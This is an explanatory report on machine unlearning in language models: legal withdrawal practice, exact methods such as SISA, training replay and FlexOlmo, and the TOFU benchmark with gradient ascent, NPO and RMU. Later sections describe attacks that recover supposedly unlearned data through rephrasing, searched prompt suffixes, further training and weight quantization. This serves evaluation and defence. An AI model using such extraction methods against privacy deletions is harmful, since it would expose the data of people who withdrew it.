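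Unlearning might offer courts an option between deleting a few files and deleting a whole model. The law firm Farella Braun + Martel's *Machine Unlearning* notes that unlearning has not yet appeared as a remedy in legal opinions.

### The usual practice: waiting for the next model

Without a deletion order, a withdrawal normally takes effect only in the next model. BigCode, an open research project led by Hugging Face and ServiceNow, has one of the most transparent procedures for handling withdrawals. It maintains The Stack, a public collection of source code for training language models that write software. Programmers can use an online tool called "Am I in The Stack?" to check whether the collection includes their code, and can ask BigCode to remove it.

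Before training its StarCoder2 models, BigCode announced a deadline of 20 November 2023 for opt-out requests. *StarCoder 2 and The Stack v2* (Lozhkov et al., 2024) reports that BigCode then removed 1,561 repositories belonging to 91 users and organizations. This kept their code out of the models' training data, except for any copies in other people's repositories. Anyone who asked after the deadline could have their code removed from later versions of the collection, but StarCoder2 had already been trained on it.

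People who download The Stack must agree to move to the newest usable version when BigCode removes something. That obligation does not extend to models already trained on an older version. Because the dataset is public, programmers can check whether BigCode has removed their code from it.

Anthropic's terms for Claude follow the same principle when a user switches off training or deletes a conversation. When Anthropic introduced this system in August 2025, it extended storage to five years for users who allow training, so one conversation could be available for several generations of models. Deleting a chat keeps it out of a new model only if the user does so before the training run starts. After that, the deletion applies only from the next model onward. Users cannot check whether their chats were left out, because a collection of private chats cannot be opened to the public as The Stack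 is.

Developers can defend keeping a model trained on data that was later withdrawn by arguing that they had permission when they trained it. Similarly, under European law, withdrawing consent does not make earlier use unlawful. But the model stays in service after the withdrawal, and its developer keeps earning money from what it learned. The main disagreement is over whether that counts as a new use of the data or merely the result of an old one. The FTC did not let Everalbum keep its models, but the company had misled people from the start.

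### The cost of retraining and the copies it cannot reach

The most obvious reason to wait is the cost of retraining. The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that training xAI's large model Grok 4 cost about $490 million. Ever's 36,000 deactivations over about four years come to roughly 25 a day, and a popular chatbot has far more users than Ever did. Retraining a model like Grok 4 after every request would be far too expensive. Even monthly retraining would cost almost $6 billion a year, and the developer would have to test each new version.

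If the developer instead saves the requests for the next planned model, as Liu suggests, this adds little work beyond filtering the data. With one new model a year, people would wait about six months on average, plus the time needed for training and testing. Retraining methods that use less computation could shorten the wait for models designed with deletion in mind.

Releasing a new model also leaves the old ones in place. Developers often keep earlier versions available for businesses that have built products on them, and may store them long after that. In November 2025 Anthropic committed to preserving the weights of every model it has publicly released for at least as long as the company exists, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. If someone withdraws a chat after one of these models was trained on it, the model will stay in storage indefinitely, even if nobody can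 use it.

Developers of open models such as StarCoder2 have no control over the copies. People have downloaded the weights, trained them further for other purposes and published the results. BigCode could retrain StarCoder2 without a late requester's code, but it could not recall these versions. Companies that license their models privately have a better chance of getting copies deleted, because they know who their customers are and can require deletion in the contract. Clarifai told Trahan's office that it had not shared the OkCupid data with third parties. According to The Next Web's *Clarifai says it deleted 3 million OkCupid user photos*, it is still unknown whether the models trained on that data survive elsewhere, through licensing or in other models derived from them.

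## Shards, training replay and removable modules: models built for later deletion

Removing one document from an ordinary model takes a lot of computation because the document may have influenced every weight. A developer can limit that influence before training starts by deciding which part of the model, or which stretch of the training run, each document can affect. To remove a document, the developer then has to repeat or discard only that part. Researchers have built several models this way and judge them against a formal definition of exact unlearning.

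### The definition of exact unlearning

Let D be the training data and F the forget set. D∖F is D without F, which is the retain set. A is the training procedure, so A(D) is the model that comes out of training on D. U is the unlearning procedure. It takes the trained model, the data and the forget set, and produces a new model. Unlearning is exact if, for every set S of possible models,

P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] = P[A(D∖F) ∈ S]

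Here P is probability, and "∈ S" means that the resulting model belongs to S. Unlearning must therefore be exactly as likely to produce any given kind of model as retraining without the forget set.

The definition uses probabilities because training involves chance. The software starts from random weights and shuffles the data, so two runs on the same data end with different weights. Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues (2019) point out in *Machine Unlearning* that different weights therefore do not prove different training data, and that different data can produce the same weights. Nobody can confirm exact unlearning by inspecting the finished model, so the developer has to show that its procedure has the required property and that it carried the procedure out correctly. Matching a retrained model's outputs on a limited list of prompts is not enough either, as Xu, Du and colleagues (2026)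 note in the survey *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models*.

A relaxed version of the definition allows a small difference between the two sides. In the form given in *Hard to Forget* (2021), a study of attacks on unlearning, it reads:

P[U(A(D), D, F) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · P[A(D∖F) ∈ S] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) limits how much more likely any outcome can be after unlearning than after retraining. The limit is a factor of e^ε, which is about 1.1 when ε is 0.1, 2.7 when ε is 1, and 22,000 when ε is 10. The number δ (delta) is a small probability added to this limit, which lets some rare outcomes exceed that factor. When both are zero, every outcome has the same probability after unlearning as after retraining, so unlearning is exact.

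Suppose one in a thousand models retrained without Marta Lindgren's documents would still give out her old address, by guessing from other records. With ε = 1 and δ = 0.00001, at most about 2.7 in a thousand unlearned models may do so. With ε = 10, the formula gives a limit above 100 percent, which rules out nothing. So a guarantee of this kind means little until the developer states both ε and δ.

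### SISA: one model per shard

The best-known method for exact unlearning is SISA training, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in the same paper. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. It works as follows:

1. The developer splits the training data at random into equal parts called shards, with each item in only one shard.
2. It trains a separate model on each shard. The models exchange no information during training, so an item can affect only the model for its own shard.
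3. Within each shard, it adds the data in slices and saves a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) before each new slice.
4. To answer a question, it runs all the models and combines their results, by majority vote or by averaging their probabilities.
5. When someone withdraws an item, it finds the shard and slice that contain it, loads the last checkpoint from before that slice, and trains that one model again without the item.

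With 20 equal shards, one deletion requires repeating at most 1/20 of full training. Resuming from a checkpoint partway through the shard reduces this further, by at most a third on average. Most of the saving comes from sharding, but that saving shrinks quickly when the developer handles requests in batches.

A random deletion misses any particular shard with probability 19/20 = 0.95. Fifty random deletions all miss it with probability 0.95⁵⁰, or about 0.077. The expected number of affected shards is therefore 20 × (1 − 0.95⁵⁰), or about 18.5.

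| Random deletions handled together | Affected shards, out of 20 | Cost compared with full retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 10 | 8.0 | 40% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 50 | 18.5 | 92% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

Handling the same fifty requests one at a time would take as much computation as two and a half full trainings (50 × 1/20). That is far less than retraining an ordinary model fifty times, but much more than retraining it once for all fifty. SISA is therefore most useful to a developer that receives few requests and wants to act on each one quickly. The Ever app lost about 25 users a day. Even if Everalbum had kept each person's photos in a single shard, a daily round of deletions would have affected 14 or 15 of 20 shards.

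In experiments, Bourtoule and colleagues found that the speed-up disappears once the number of requests exceeds about three times the number of shards. They considered this acceptable because, according to research they cite, people ask to remove only about one item in a million. But the speed-up depends on the number of requests per shard, regardless of the dataset's size. In a collection of a billion documents, one in a million is a thousand requests, enough to affect all 20 shards if the developer handles them together.

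Using more shards would help, but each model would then learn from less data. With 20 shards of 50 slices each, SISA handled 8 deletions from a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times faster than full retraining, and 18 deletions from a set of house-number photos 2.45 times faster. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of photos in 1,000 categories, SISA handled 39 deletions only 1.36 times faster. Accuracy, measured as the share of photos for which the right category was among the model's first five guesses, fell by more than 19 points. In another test with ten shards, starting from a model already trained on public images reduced the drop in accuracy to less than one point. However, SISA doesn't cover those public images, so removing one would mean retraining the starting model.

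The developer can also group data by how likely people are to withdraw it. For example, if users in one country have stronger legal rights, putting their data in a few small shards confines most deletions to those shards. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that separating groups this way could make the model less fair to them.

SISA's guarantee of exact deletion also assumes that people decide what to withdraw without reference to the published model, as Gupta, Jung and colleagues (2021) explain in *Adaptive Machine Unlearning*. In practice, people often complain because they have seen a chatbot's answer, as Holmen did. That answer depends on how the data was randomly split, so the requests do too, and the remaining data is no longer a random split in the same sense. Gupta and colleagues restore a guarantee for such cases by assigning items to each shard independently of the others.

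For language models, the computation needed to run every shard's model is a serious obstacle. A developer with 20 shards would have to run 20 models to generate each word of an answer. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, calls the overhead prohibitive at this scale, and Lizzo and Heck likewise find SISA-style methods rarely practical for modern language models. Each shard model would also have to learn grammar and general knowledge from a twentieth of the text.

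### Replaying the end of training

Another way to save work is to keep a single model and repeat only the training that came after the withdrawn document. *Unlearning at Scale* (Abdullah X, 2025) compares this to a database recovering from a crash by loading an old copy and repeating the logged changes.

Training software processes a batch in smaller groups of texts called microbatches. For each one, the method writes a record of 32 bytes. The record contains:

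- a fingerprint of the identifiers of the texts, in order;
- the random seed, which fixes every "random" choice the software makes;
- the learning rate, which sets the size of the adjustments;
- the number of the training step, and a mark if the microbatch completes that step;
- the length of the microbatch and a checksum for detecting errors.

The log contains no text. It takes up about 26 megabytes for 800,000 microbatches, while one full checkpoint of a model with 1.3 billion weights takes up about 13 gigabytes.

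When a request arrives, the developer identifies the forget set, which consists of the withdrawn texts and their near-copies, and loads the latest checkpoint from before any of them entered training. The software then repeats every later step in the original order, with the recorded seeds and learning rates, but without the adjustments from the forget set. Recalculating those steps also removes the withdrawn texts' indirect influence on later adjustments.

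The result is bit-identical to a run in which the withdrawn texts never contributed, with every stored digit of every weight the same, if three conditions hold. First, the checkpoint must be free of the forget set's influence. In an early trial with a toy model, Abdullah X started from a checkpoint that already contained some of that influence, and the weights did not match. Second, the software versions, type of hardware and number format must stay the same. Computers round after each calculation, so adding numbers in a different order can change the last digits, and later training steps can enlarge these differences. Third, the software must add up the adjustments in a batch instead of averaging them, because removing one text from an average changes the share of all the others.

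The first version of the paper showed an exact match only for a tiny model on an ordinary processor. A later revision showed one for models of 160 million, 1 billion and 2.8 billion weights, each on a single GPU (the kind of chip used for training). The largest, a Pythia model, was tested with a random 5 percent deletion. These runs replayed additional training of existing models, so the method has not yet removed anything from a model's original training. Large developers train on thousands of GPUs, and Abdullah X has not demonstrated an exact match on more than one.

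The comparison run also differs slightly from ordinary retraining because it keeps each withdrawn text's place in the sequence but gives the text no effect. A new run on the retain set would close the gaps and form different batches. This hardly matters to someone who wants their data gone, because neither run learns from it. Similarly, SISA is exact relative to SISA training on the remaining data, which produces a different model from ordinary training. In both methods, the developer chooses the training algorithm A in the definition.

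Replay saves little computation when the withdrawn texts are scattered through the training data. If the model goes through its data once, deleting one random text requires repeating half of training on average. With fifty deletions, the earliest text will typically lie about 2 percent of the way in, so the developer has to repeat about 98 percent of training, slightly more than the 92 percent for SISA with 20 shards. Replay works much better if the developer trains last on the data people are most likely to withdraw, such as users' chats.

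Replay's main advantage over SISA is that it produces one normal model. It could also be easier to check than most remedies, because an auditor with the log, the clean checkpoint, the retained data and matching hardware could repeat the replay and compare the result digit by digit. The auditor would still have to trust that the log and the data are genuine. Abdullah X acknowledges that the checksums offer no protection against an operator who replaces both a file and its checksum. The developer must also delete the old model, any later checkpoints and the backups of the source text, steps the experiments did not cover.

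### FlexOlmo: removing a whole dataset at once

A developer can avoid repeating any training if it keeps each data owner's contribution in a separate part of the model. *FlexOlmo* (Shi, Bhagia and colleagues, 2025) describes such a model, built at the Allen Institute for AI. The model uses a mixture of experts, a common design in which parts of each layer exist in several versions, called experts. A small component, the router, chooses which experts process each piece of text.

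Developers normally train all the experts together on all the data. In FlexOlmo, the institute first trained a public model with 7 billion weights on a trillion tokens of web text. Each data owner would then receive a copy, add an expert, and train only that expert and its entry in the router on the owner's own data. The public weights stay frozen, so the owner's data cannot affect them. The institute would then combine the finished experts into one model without seeing the owners' data. To withdraw a dataset, the operator deletes its expert and the matching router entry, with no further training.

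Shi and colleagues tested this with seven datasets standing in for private collections: news, creative writing, code, academic papers, educational text, mathematics and Reddit posts. The combined model had 37 billion weights and used 20 billion at a time. It averaged 52.4 across 31 tasks, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. The largest gains were in mathematics, from 8.2 to 48.5, and coding, from 1.1 to 17.2. An owner's departure can therefore make the model much worse in one field. When the team removed the news expert, the model wrote worse news articles but did about as well as before on unrelated tasks.

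If the experts never train together, deletion is exact in the formal sense, because what remains is the model that the institute would have built without that owner. However, in an optional step after combining the experts, the team trained the router a little more on public text resembling the private datasets. This adjusted every expert's router entry while the expert later removed was still in place, so a slight trace of it may survive in the other entries. The version without this step scored 51.3, which is 1.1 points lower and seems a small loss for exact deletion.

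Removal works only for a whole dataset. If a journalist wants one article taken out of the news collection, the owner must retrain the news expert on the rest. Each expert trained on 50 billion tokens, so this is far less work than repeating the trillion tokens of public training. But data in the public part has no separate module to remove. Lindgren's newsletter, directory page and blog post came from the web, so removing their influence from FlexOlmo would require retraining the public model and then all the experts built on it.

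Removing an expert, like retraining, does not remove duplicates of the text elsewhere in the data or copies that others have downloaded. While the expert is in use, the model may also reveal some of the expert's training text. Shi and colleagues tested this by giving models the openings of 10,000 mathematics documents and ten attempts to continue each one. They counted a document as extracted if at least one attempt came very close to the original. The extraction rate was 1.6 percent for a model trained only on the mathematics data, 0.7 percent for FlexOlmo and 0.1 percent for the public model, which had never seen these documents but could complete some predictable passages. For private or sensitive data, they recommend training the expert with differential privacy.

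### A guarantee for about half the cost of retraining

Differential privacy is an older guarantee with the same mathematical form as the relaxed definition of unlearning. It limits in advance how much any one person's record can change the result of a calculation, usually by adding random noise. A model trained this way already meets the relaxed standard for any single record, according to *Towards Certified Unlearning for Deep Neural Networks* (2024). The developer would not have to do anything when a request to delete that record came in.

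Bourtoule and colleagues do not accept differential privacy as deletion, because each record keeps a small influence. Eliminating every record's influence would require ε = 0, and the model could then learn nothing. A small ε also requires noise that makes the model less accurate. Heinzler, Malihi and Sanyal (2026) show in *Less Noise, Same Certificate* that unlearning may need less noise, because it only has to match retraining on one particular retain set, while differential privacy has to hide a record whatever the rest of the data looks like.

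*DP2Unlearning* (Al Mahmud, Jebreel and colleagues, 2025) has the developer first train a base model under differential privacy and store it permanently. The developer can either limit each text's adjustment to the weights and add noise, or replace revealing phrases in the text, such as names and places, with similar ones chosen partly at random. The developer then trains the base model further on the original, unprotected data to recover its accuracy, and releases the result. When a deletion request arrives, the developer discards the released model and repeats only the further training from the stored base model, without the forget set.

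The withdrawn text has then affected the new model only through the protected base. Al Mahmud and colleagues chose ε = 1 after trying values from 0.5 to 100. They tested the method on questions and answers about invented authors, which they added to two existing models. For Llama 2, a model from Meta with 7 billion weights, they compared it with retraining after removing 5 percent of these authors:

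| | Retraining on the retain set | DP2Unlearning, ε = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Usefulness on the remaining material (0 to 1) | 0.571 | 0.532 |
| Time per request | 1 h 36 min | 45 min |

The loss of usefulness is about 7 percent. The first training took 2 hours 43 minutes, against 1 hour 40 minutes for ordinary training, so the method saves time overall from the second request onward. The team also used a statistical test to check whether the unlearned model's answers about the removed authors differed from the retrained model's. Scores range from 0 to 1, and those below 0.05 count as a clear difference. Llama 2's score was 0.87 when 5 percent of the authors were removed but only 0.18 when 10 percent were. Both scores pass, but even a high score only means that the test found no clear difference.

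The formal guarantee is weaker than "ε = 1" suggests, at least for the phrase-replacement version, which was the one used with Llama 2. The paper notes that privacy loss adds up over all the replacements in a document. If ε = 1 applies to each replaced phrase, a document with twenty replacements has a total ε of 20. The inventors of differential privacy consider anything above 10 too weak to protect against disclosure, and recommend 1 or less. The guarantee also covers only the added questions and answers, because Llama 2's original training had no such protection.

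Al Mahmud and colleagues argue that the law doesn't require complete removal, because the GDPR stops applying once personal data is anonymous. Their argument fits the EDPB's 2024 test for anonymous models better than it fits the 2026 draft, which sets guaranteed deletion as the standard for unlearning. Limiting what a model can disclose about someone is useful protection, but the data still has some influence on the model.

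### Deciding before training

A developer has to choose these methods before it trains the model. It cannot split an existing model into shards, reconstruct a log it never kept, or move what a model has learned from one newspaper into a separate expert. Lizzo and Heck likewise note that sharding and checkpoints are of no use to a developer whose model is already finished and deployed. Even *Rewind-to-Delete* (2024), a simpler method that resumes training from an earlier checkpoint without the withdrawn data, requires the developer to have saved that checkpoint.

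The method in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks* (Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues, 2025) is a partial exception because it places no conditions on the original training. The developer continues training the finished model on the retain set while adding noise, until the model meets the relaxed definition for a chosen ε and δ. This requires access to the retained data, and the noise can badly damage the model's accuracy. *Sequential Subspace Noise Injection Prevents Accuracy Collapse in Certified Unlearning* (2026) tries to solve the accuracy problem by changing how the method adds noise. Koloskova and colleagues leave more complex model designs to future work.

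Building a model for later deletion does not always provide a formal guarantee of forgetting either. *Models Designed to Forget* (2026) describes a model that stores what is specific to individual training examples in a separate memory, so a developer can delete an example's key and make the model forget that example almost at once. The evidence that this works comes from tests of whether an outsider can tell that the example was in the training data.

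The timing also affects developers' incentives, because they pay for shards, logs or protected training at the start and often lose some model quality, while the benefit depends on how many people later ask for deletion and whether a regulator insists on it. A developer that did not prepare can still retrain the whole model. If that is too expensive, it has to try approximate unlearning on weights that were not designed for it.

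## Unlearning two hundred invented authors

To check how well approximate unlearning has worked, researchers need to compare the result with a model that was never trained on the withdrawn data, but nobody has such a model for a large chatbot. Maini, Feng and colleagues (2024) got around this in *TOFU* (Task of Fictitious Unlearning) by inventing the people to be forgotten. Their benchmark is still one of the most widely used tests of unlearning in language models, according to *UnlearningSoup* (2026).

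### Why the authors are invented

Maini and colleagues had GPT-4 write 20 questions and answers about each of 200 invented authors, or 4,000 pairs. They specified each author's birthplace, birth year, genre and parents' professions in advance. In a first attempt without these details, GPT-4 had given most of the authors a birth year in the 1970s and filled their book titles with words like "echoes" and "whispers".

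The team then fine-tuned two open models, Llama 2 and Microsoft's smaller Phi-1.5, on the pairs. Llama 2's answers contained about 36 percent of the wording of the correct ones before fine-tuning and 98 percent afterwards. An unlearning method has to make the model forget 2, 10 or 20 of the authors (1, 5 or 10 percent) and remember the rest. Its computation must be proportional to the number of questions it removes, which rules out retraining.

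The forget set is complete because the authors are fictitious and no news article or old web page mentions them. The problem Liu described for "Biden is the US president" therefore does not arise. Researchers make the comparison model, called the retain model, by fine-tuning the original Llama 2 on only the remaining authors, which takes little compute.

The setup imitates a private person who appears in a single Wikipedia article, but it is easier than Marta Lindgren's case. Her newsletter would be one document among billions in a model's main training, whereas the invented authors were all added in a short final stage. Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) point out in *SoK*, a survey of unlearning methods, that such late additions are more separate from the model's other knowledge and easier to control. Models also tend to lose recently learned material during any further training, so part of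 a method's success on TOFU may be due to ordinary forgetting.

### How forget quality works

A model that avoids the exact wording of an answer may still favor the correct fact. TOFU therefore compares probabilities. For each question, it takes a reworded version of the correct answer and five wrong answers in the same style, and calculates

truth ratio = (average probability of the wrong answers) / (probability of the reworded correct answer)

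with each probability adjusted for the length of the answer. One question asks what genre the author Carmen Montenegro writes in. The correct answer is historical fiction, and one of the wrong ones is romance. If a model gives the correct answer a probability of 0.6 and the wrong ones 0.1 on average, the ratio is 0.17. A ratio near 1 means that the model has no preference for the truth.

The unlearned model and the retain model each produce one ratio per forgotten question. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test measures the largest gap between the two distributions of ratios. Forget quality is the test's p-value, the probability of a gap at least that large if both models' ratios came from the same distribution. Values above 0.05 count as a pass. A model that has learned all 200 authors scores about 2 × 10⁻¹⁹ on the 10 percent task.

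The smallest task is easy to pass because it has only 40 questions, so the two distributions can be about 30 percentage points apart at their widest point and still pass. With 400 questions, the limit is about 10 points. A developer with a real deletion request could not calculate forget quality, because that requires the retrained model that unlearning is supposed to make unnecessary.

The second score, model utility, measures what the model can still do. It combines nine results on the remaining invented authors, real authors and general facts, so that one very bad result can pull down the whole score.

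### Gradient ascent and the first results

Gradient ascent reverses the usual training objective by lowering log p, where p is the probability of the recorded answer. Since log p has no lower limit, the procedure keeps changing the weights long after the answer has become unlikely, and the model's text becomes incoherent. In an example from Maini and colleagues, a model answers a question about one author's plans with a sentence that trails off into "running running running".

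They also tried three variants. Gradient difference adds normal training on the remaining authors. Another variant keeps the model's predictions about those authors close to what they were before. The last trains the model to reply "I do not know" or something similar.

None of the four methods worked. When Llama 2 was trained to forget two authors, forget quality never rose above 0.01. On the larger tasks, some models reached high forget quality, but by then they were useless for anything else. In one run that used gradient difference to forget ten authors, unlearning did the most damage to knowledge that resembled the forget set. Answers about the other invented authors deteriorated sharply, answers about real authors less so, and answers about general facts hardly at all.

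### Negative preference optimization

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, or NPO, kept the basic idea of gradient ascent but gave it a brake. Let r be the answer's current probability divided by its probability before unlearning. NPO minimizes

(2/β) · log(1 + r^β)

averaged over the forget set, where β is a setting above zero. This loss cannot fall below zero. Its adjustments point in the same direction as those of gradient ascent, multiplied by a weight of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1 and so is the weight. With β = 1, once an answer has become a hundred times less likely, the weight is about 0.02 and the method almost leaves that answer alone. The team proved for a simple classifier that the weights drift from their starting point in proportion to the number of steps under gradient ascent, but only with its logarithm under NPO.

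On TOFU, versions of NPO came close to perfect forget quality for two authors and were the only methods to pass for ten. For 20 authors, only NPO combined with training on the retain set passed while keeping the model useful. With more weight on the retain set, this combination passed even when the model had to forget 90 percent of the authors. The team was surprised that training on the retain set improved forgetting as well as utility. They suggest that this training preserves the form of an answer while NPO removes the facts, so the model replies in fluent sentences with the wrong details. The retain model does the same when asked about an author who was not in its training data.

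Each method's reported scores come from the stage of unlearning where it did best. When the team checked gradient ascent after every step on the two-author task, it also passed briefly and then collapsed. A developer without a retain model would not know when to stop.

### Changing internal representations

A language model turns its input into long lists of numbers, called representations, which each layer passes on to the next. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) scrambles them for the forgotten topic. Li, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *The WMDP Benchmark*, introduced it to make models forget knowledge useful for building weapons. It minimizes

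‖h(x_f) − c·u‖² + α · ‖h(x_r) − h₀(x_r)‖²

h is the representation at a chosen layer, x_f is a text from the forget set, and x_r is a text from the retain set. The first term pushes the representation of x_f toward a target vector with a fixed random direction u and a length set by c. The second term keeps the representation of x_r near h₀, its value before unlearning, and α sets the balance between the two terms.

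RMU does not reverse the training loss, so it avoids the runaway behavior of gradient ascent, but it depends on well-chosen settings. Ren and colleagues describe work in which RMU failed in deeper layers, where representation vectors are naturally longer, until the researchers scaled the target to match.

### Scores in 2025 and 2026

The two-author task was nearly solved within months. *Reversing the Forget-Retain Objectives* (2024) reported a forget quality of 0.99 out of 1. Without changing the main model's weights, the method trains a small assistant model to memorize the forget set and subtracts the assistant's word scores from the main model's. A near-perfect forget quality is therefore possible even when nothing has been removed from the original model and a second model has been deliberately trained on the withdrawn data.

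In 2025 the benchmark's maintainers compared eight methods on a wider set of measures and gave each method 27 attempts to find good settings. Dorna, Mekala and colleagues (2025), in *OpenUnlearning*, scored how far the answers had disappeared, how well the model kept its abilities, and privacy, meaning whether statistical attacks on the model give the same results as on the retain model. These attacks try to tell whether a text was in the training data. Some of their results, on a scale from 0 to 1:

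| | Forgetting | Privacy | Usefulness | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retain model | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.58 |
| SimNPO (a simplified NPO) | 0.32 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.53 |
| RMU | 0.47 | 0.50 | 0.61 | 0.52 |
| NPO | 0.52 | 0.06 | 0.99 | 0.15 |
| Gradient difference | 0.97 | 0.003 | 0.79 | 0.009 |

The retain model scores only 0.31 for forgetting, although it was never trained on the authors, because some wording and answers are easy to guess. A method should aim to match that level. Gradient difference goes far beyond it and makes the true answers abnormally unlikely, so its privacy score is close to zero. An outsider could use the anomaly to work out whose data the developer had removed. SimNPO comes closest to the retain model overall, but Dorna and colleagues warn that other ways of combining the scores produce very different rankings. NPO, the best method of early 2024, drops to 0.15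 here because of its privacy score.

Results from 2026 are higher but harder to compare. On the 20-author task with an 8-billion-weight Llama 3.1, *Attention Smoothing Is All You Need For Unlearning* (2026) reports 77 percent for forgetting and 72 percent for utility, against 57 and 66 percent for a version of NPO. The paper's forgetting measure differs from TOFU's forget quality. Lizzo and Heck, who use the original measure, single out the method UNLEARN for passing with little loss of other abilities and place another method, FLAT, just below the threshold.

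Newer tests are also meant to be more realistic. *Preserving Utility in Continual LLM Unlearning via Orthogonal Projections* (2026) sends deletion requests one after another and measures forget quality over all of them at the end, so a method scores lower if an early deletion does not last. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) adds rephrased questions to TOFU and also uses RWKU, a benchmark about real celebrities whom models already know from their main training. RWKU supplies no retain set, so the researchers used ten other celebrities as a substitute. A developer handling real requests would also have to put together a substitute retain set.

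### Asking differently

All these scores measure how a model responds to the benchmark's own questions. Dorna and colleagues cite an experiment in which simple rephrasing raised supposedly unlearned models' scores on the forgotten material tenfold. Ren and colleagues describe a test on TOFU itself in which a model, after gradient ascent, gave wrong answers to full questions about the forgotten authors but could still answer correctly when given only part of a question. In another experiment, researchers recovered 54 percent of the forgotten knowledge by using software to search for strings of characters to add to a prompt.

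An attack can also be so strong that its success doesn't show that the model retained the data. One method directly optimizes the numerical form of the prompt and can make a model produce facts it never learned. A fair test therefore has to include the same attack on a model that was never trained on the data.

Ren and colleagues also compared how models represent questions about forgotten authors, remaining authors and authors they had never seen, after unlearning on TOFU. Questions about forgotten authors formed a distinct cluster far from both other groups, and better forgetting scores tended to go with a clearer separation. The model evidently still recognized the forgotten authors, since erasing them should have made questions about them resemble those about unseen authors. When a prompt combined a question about a forgotten author with an ordinary one, the model also did worse on the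 ordinary question. Ren and colleagues conclude that the forgotten material works as a signal that triggers the model to display ignorance.

### Training the model further

Anyone who has a model's weights can continue training it. If the knowledge is gone, the model should need as long to learn it as a model that never had it.

In *Measure, Don't Optimize*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2026) studied 398 models released by Dorna and colleagues, each unlearned on the 20-author task with one of eight methods. They first looked for hidden traces of the authors' names. When a model's answer did not reveal the name, they translated its intermediate representations into words and checked whether part of the name was among the ten strongest candidates. In 85 percent of the models, it was there more often than in the retain model. On a scale where the retain model is 0 and the model before unlearning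 is 1, the median was 0.69. NPO did best by this measure, with a median of 0.

They then trained some of the models on questions about some of the forgotten authors and tested them on the others. Results varied widely between models unlearned by the same method. Song and colleagues sorted some of the models with a separate test, which transplants parts of one model's internal calculation into another to see how deep the deletion goes. Gradient difference models recovered 80 percent of the held-out answers when the deletion was shallow and 2.5 percent when it was deep. For RMU models, the figures were 69.5 percent and zero. Approximate unlearning can therefore withstand this attack on TOFU, but a developer can infer little about whether it will from the choice of method alone.

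Models with stronger hidden traces recovered faster, but the traces barely predicted which answers would come back. A developer can therefore use this inspection to tell that a model is at risk, but not to assure a particular person that her data will stay forgotten. When Song and colleagues trained models to score well on the inspection itself, the average trace fell from 0.67 to 0.55, but the share of answers that returned rose from 28 to 39 percent.

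*Unlearning or Obfuscating?* (2024) found that further training on harmless public text was surprisingly effective at bringing back unlearned content. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) describes a case in which researchers made a model unlearn a passage from a Harry Potter novel, then trained it on short descriptions of the characters, and the passage returned. The 2026 study identifies similar sentence structure, more than a related topic, as the main cause. A company that fine-tunes a model on its own customer questions could undo a deletion without knowing there had been one.

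These findings fit the idea that unlearning blocks a shared route to the stored facts without removing them, and that training on a few authors reopens the route for others. Eichin and colleagues' experiments also suggest a shared route, since switching off one attention head stopped their models from reciting many different passages.

### Rounding the weights

Developers often quantize a model, storing each weight with fewer digits so that the model runs on cheaper hardware. In *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested how this affects six versions of gradient ascent and NPO. They used MUSE, a successor to TOFU based on BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. At full precision, models trained with the versions designed to preserve usefulness retained on average 21 percent of the knowledge they were meant to forget. After their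 weights were rounded to 4 bits, which leaves about 16 possible values per weight within a group, they retained 83 percent.

Rounding can erase the small changes that unlearning makes to a model's weights. It replaces each weight with the nearest multiple of a step, which is the largest weight in the group divided by 2^(N−1) for N bits. If the largest weight is 0.8, the 4-bit step is 0.1. If unlearning moves a weight from 0.236 to 0.229, both values round to 0.2. With 8 bits, the step is 16 times smaller, and the two values round to different numbers.

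Unlearning methods keep their changes this small to protect the model's other abilities. TOFU's adjustments use a learning rate of at most 0.00001, while Meta trained an 8-billion-weight Llama 3 with a peak learning rate of 0.0003. Zhang, Wang and colleagues tried larger changes confined to the parts of the model most involved in the forgotten text. This reduced the recovery, but the results depended heavily on the settings.

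Rounding did much less harm on TOFU. Dorna and colleagues rounded unlearned models of about a billion weights to 4 bits per weight and measured stability on a scale where 1 means no knowledge appeared to return. The truth ratio scored 0.92 and the wording of answers 0.93. The raw probability of the correct answer scored only 0.60, so rounding partly reversed the unlearning. Further training affected the truth ratio far more, with a score of 0.43. Roughly, this means unlearned models moved back toward the forgotten answers more than twice as fast as the retain model learned them. This is a serious limitation for forget quality, which is based entirely on the truth ratio.

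A company that runs its own chatbot can prevent outsiders from retraining the model or rounding its weights. But the company may do both itself, so it should test the version it deploys for data the model was supposed to forget.

### Distilling the unlearned model into a fresh one

In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) asked whether unlearning would last if it perfectly imitated a model that had never seen the unwanted data. They trained a small model of 100 million weights on English and Korean text, and a second one on the English text alone. To make the bilingual model forget Korean, they trained it until its word predictions almost exactly matched those of the English-only model in both languages. By any test of outputs, it had forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean again, the formerly bilingual one learned the language much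 faster.

A model that started from random weights and learned to imitate the English-only model relearned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. Training one model to imitate another's predictions is called distillation, and it passes on only the abilities that show in those predictions. The team therefore used ordinary methods to make a model unlearn Korean, then distilled the result into a fresh model. This made relearning much slower for every method they tried, and in some cases almost as slow as after retraining on filtered data. In a second experiment, on forgetting multiplication and division, distillation helped less when the unlearning had gone badly. RMU had already damaged the first model's addition and subtraction, and the new model learned to imitate its poor results.

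Starting from random weights costs about as much as training a new model. A cheaper version, called UNDO, damages the old weights only partly before distillation:

new starting weights = (1 − α) · unlearned weights + α · β · random noise

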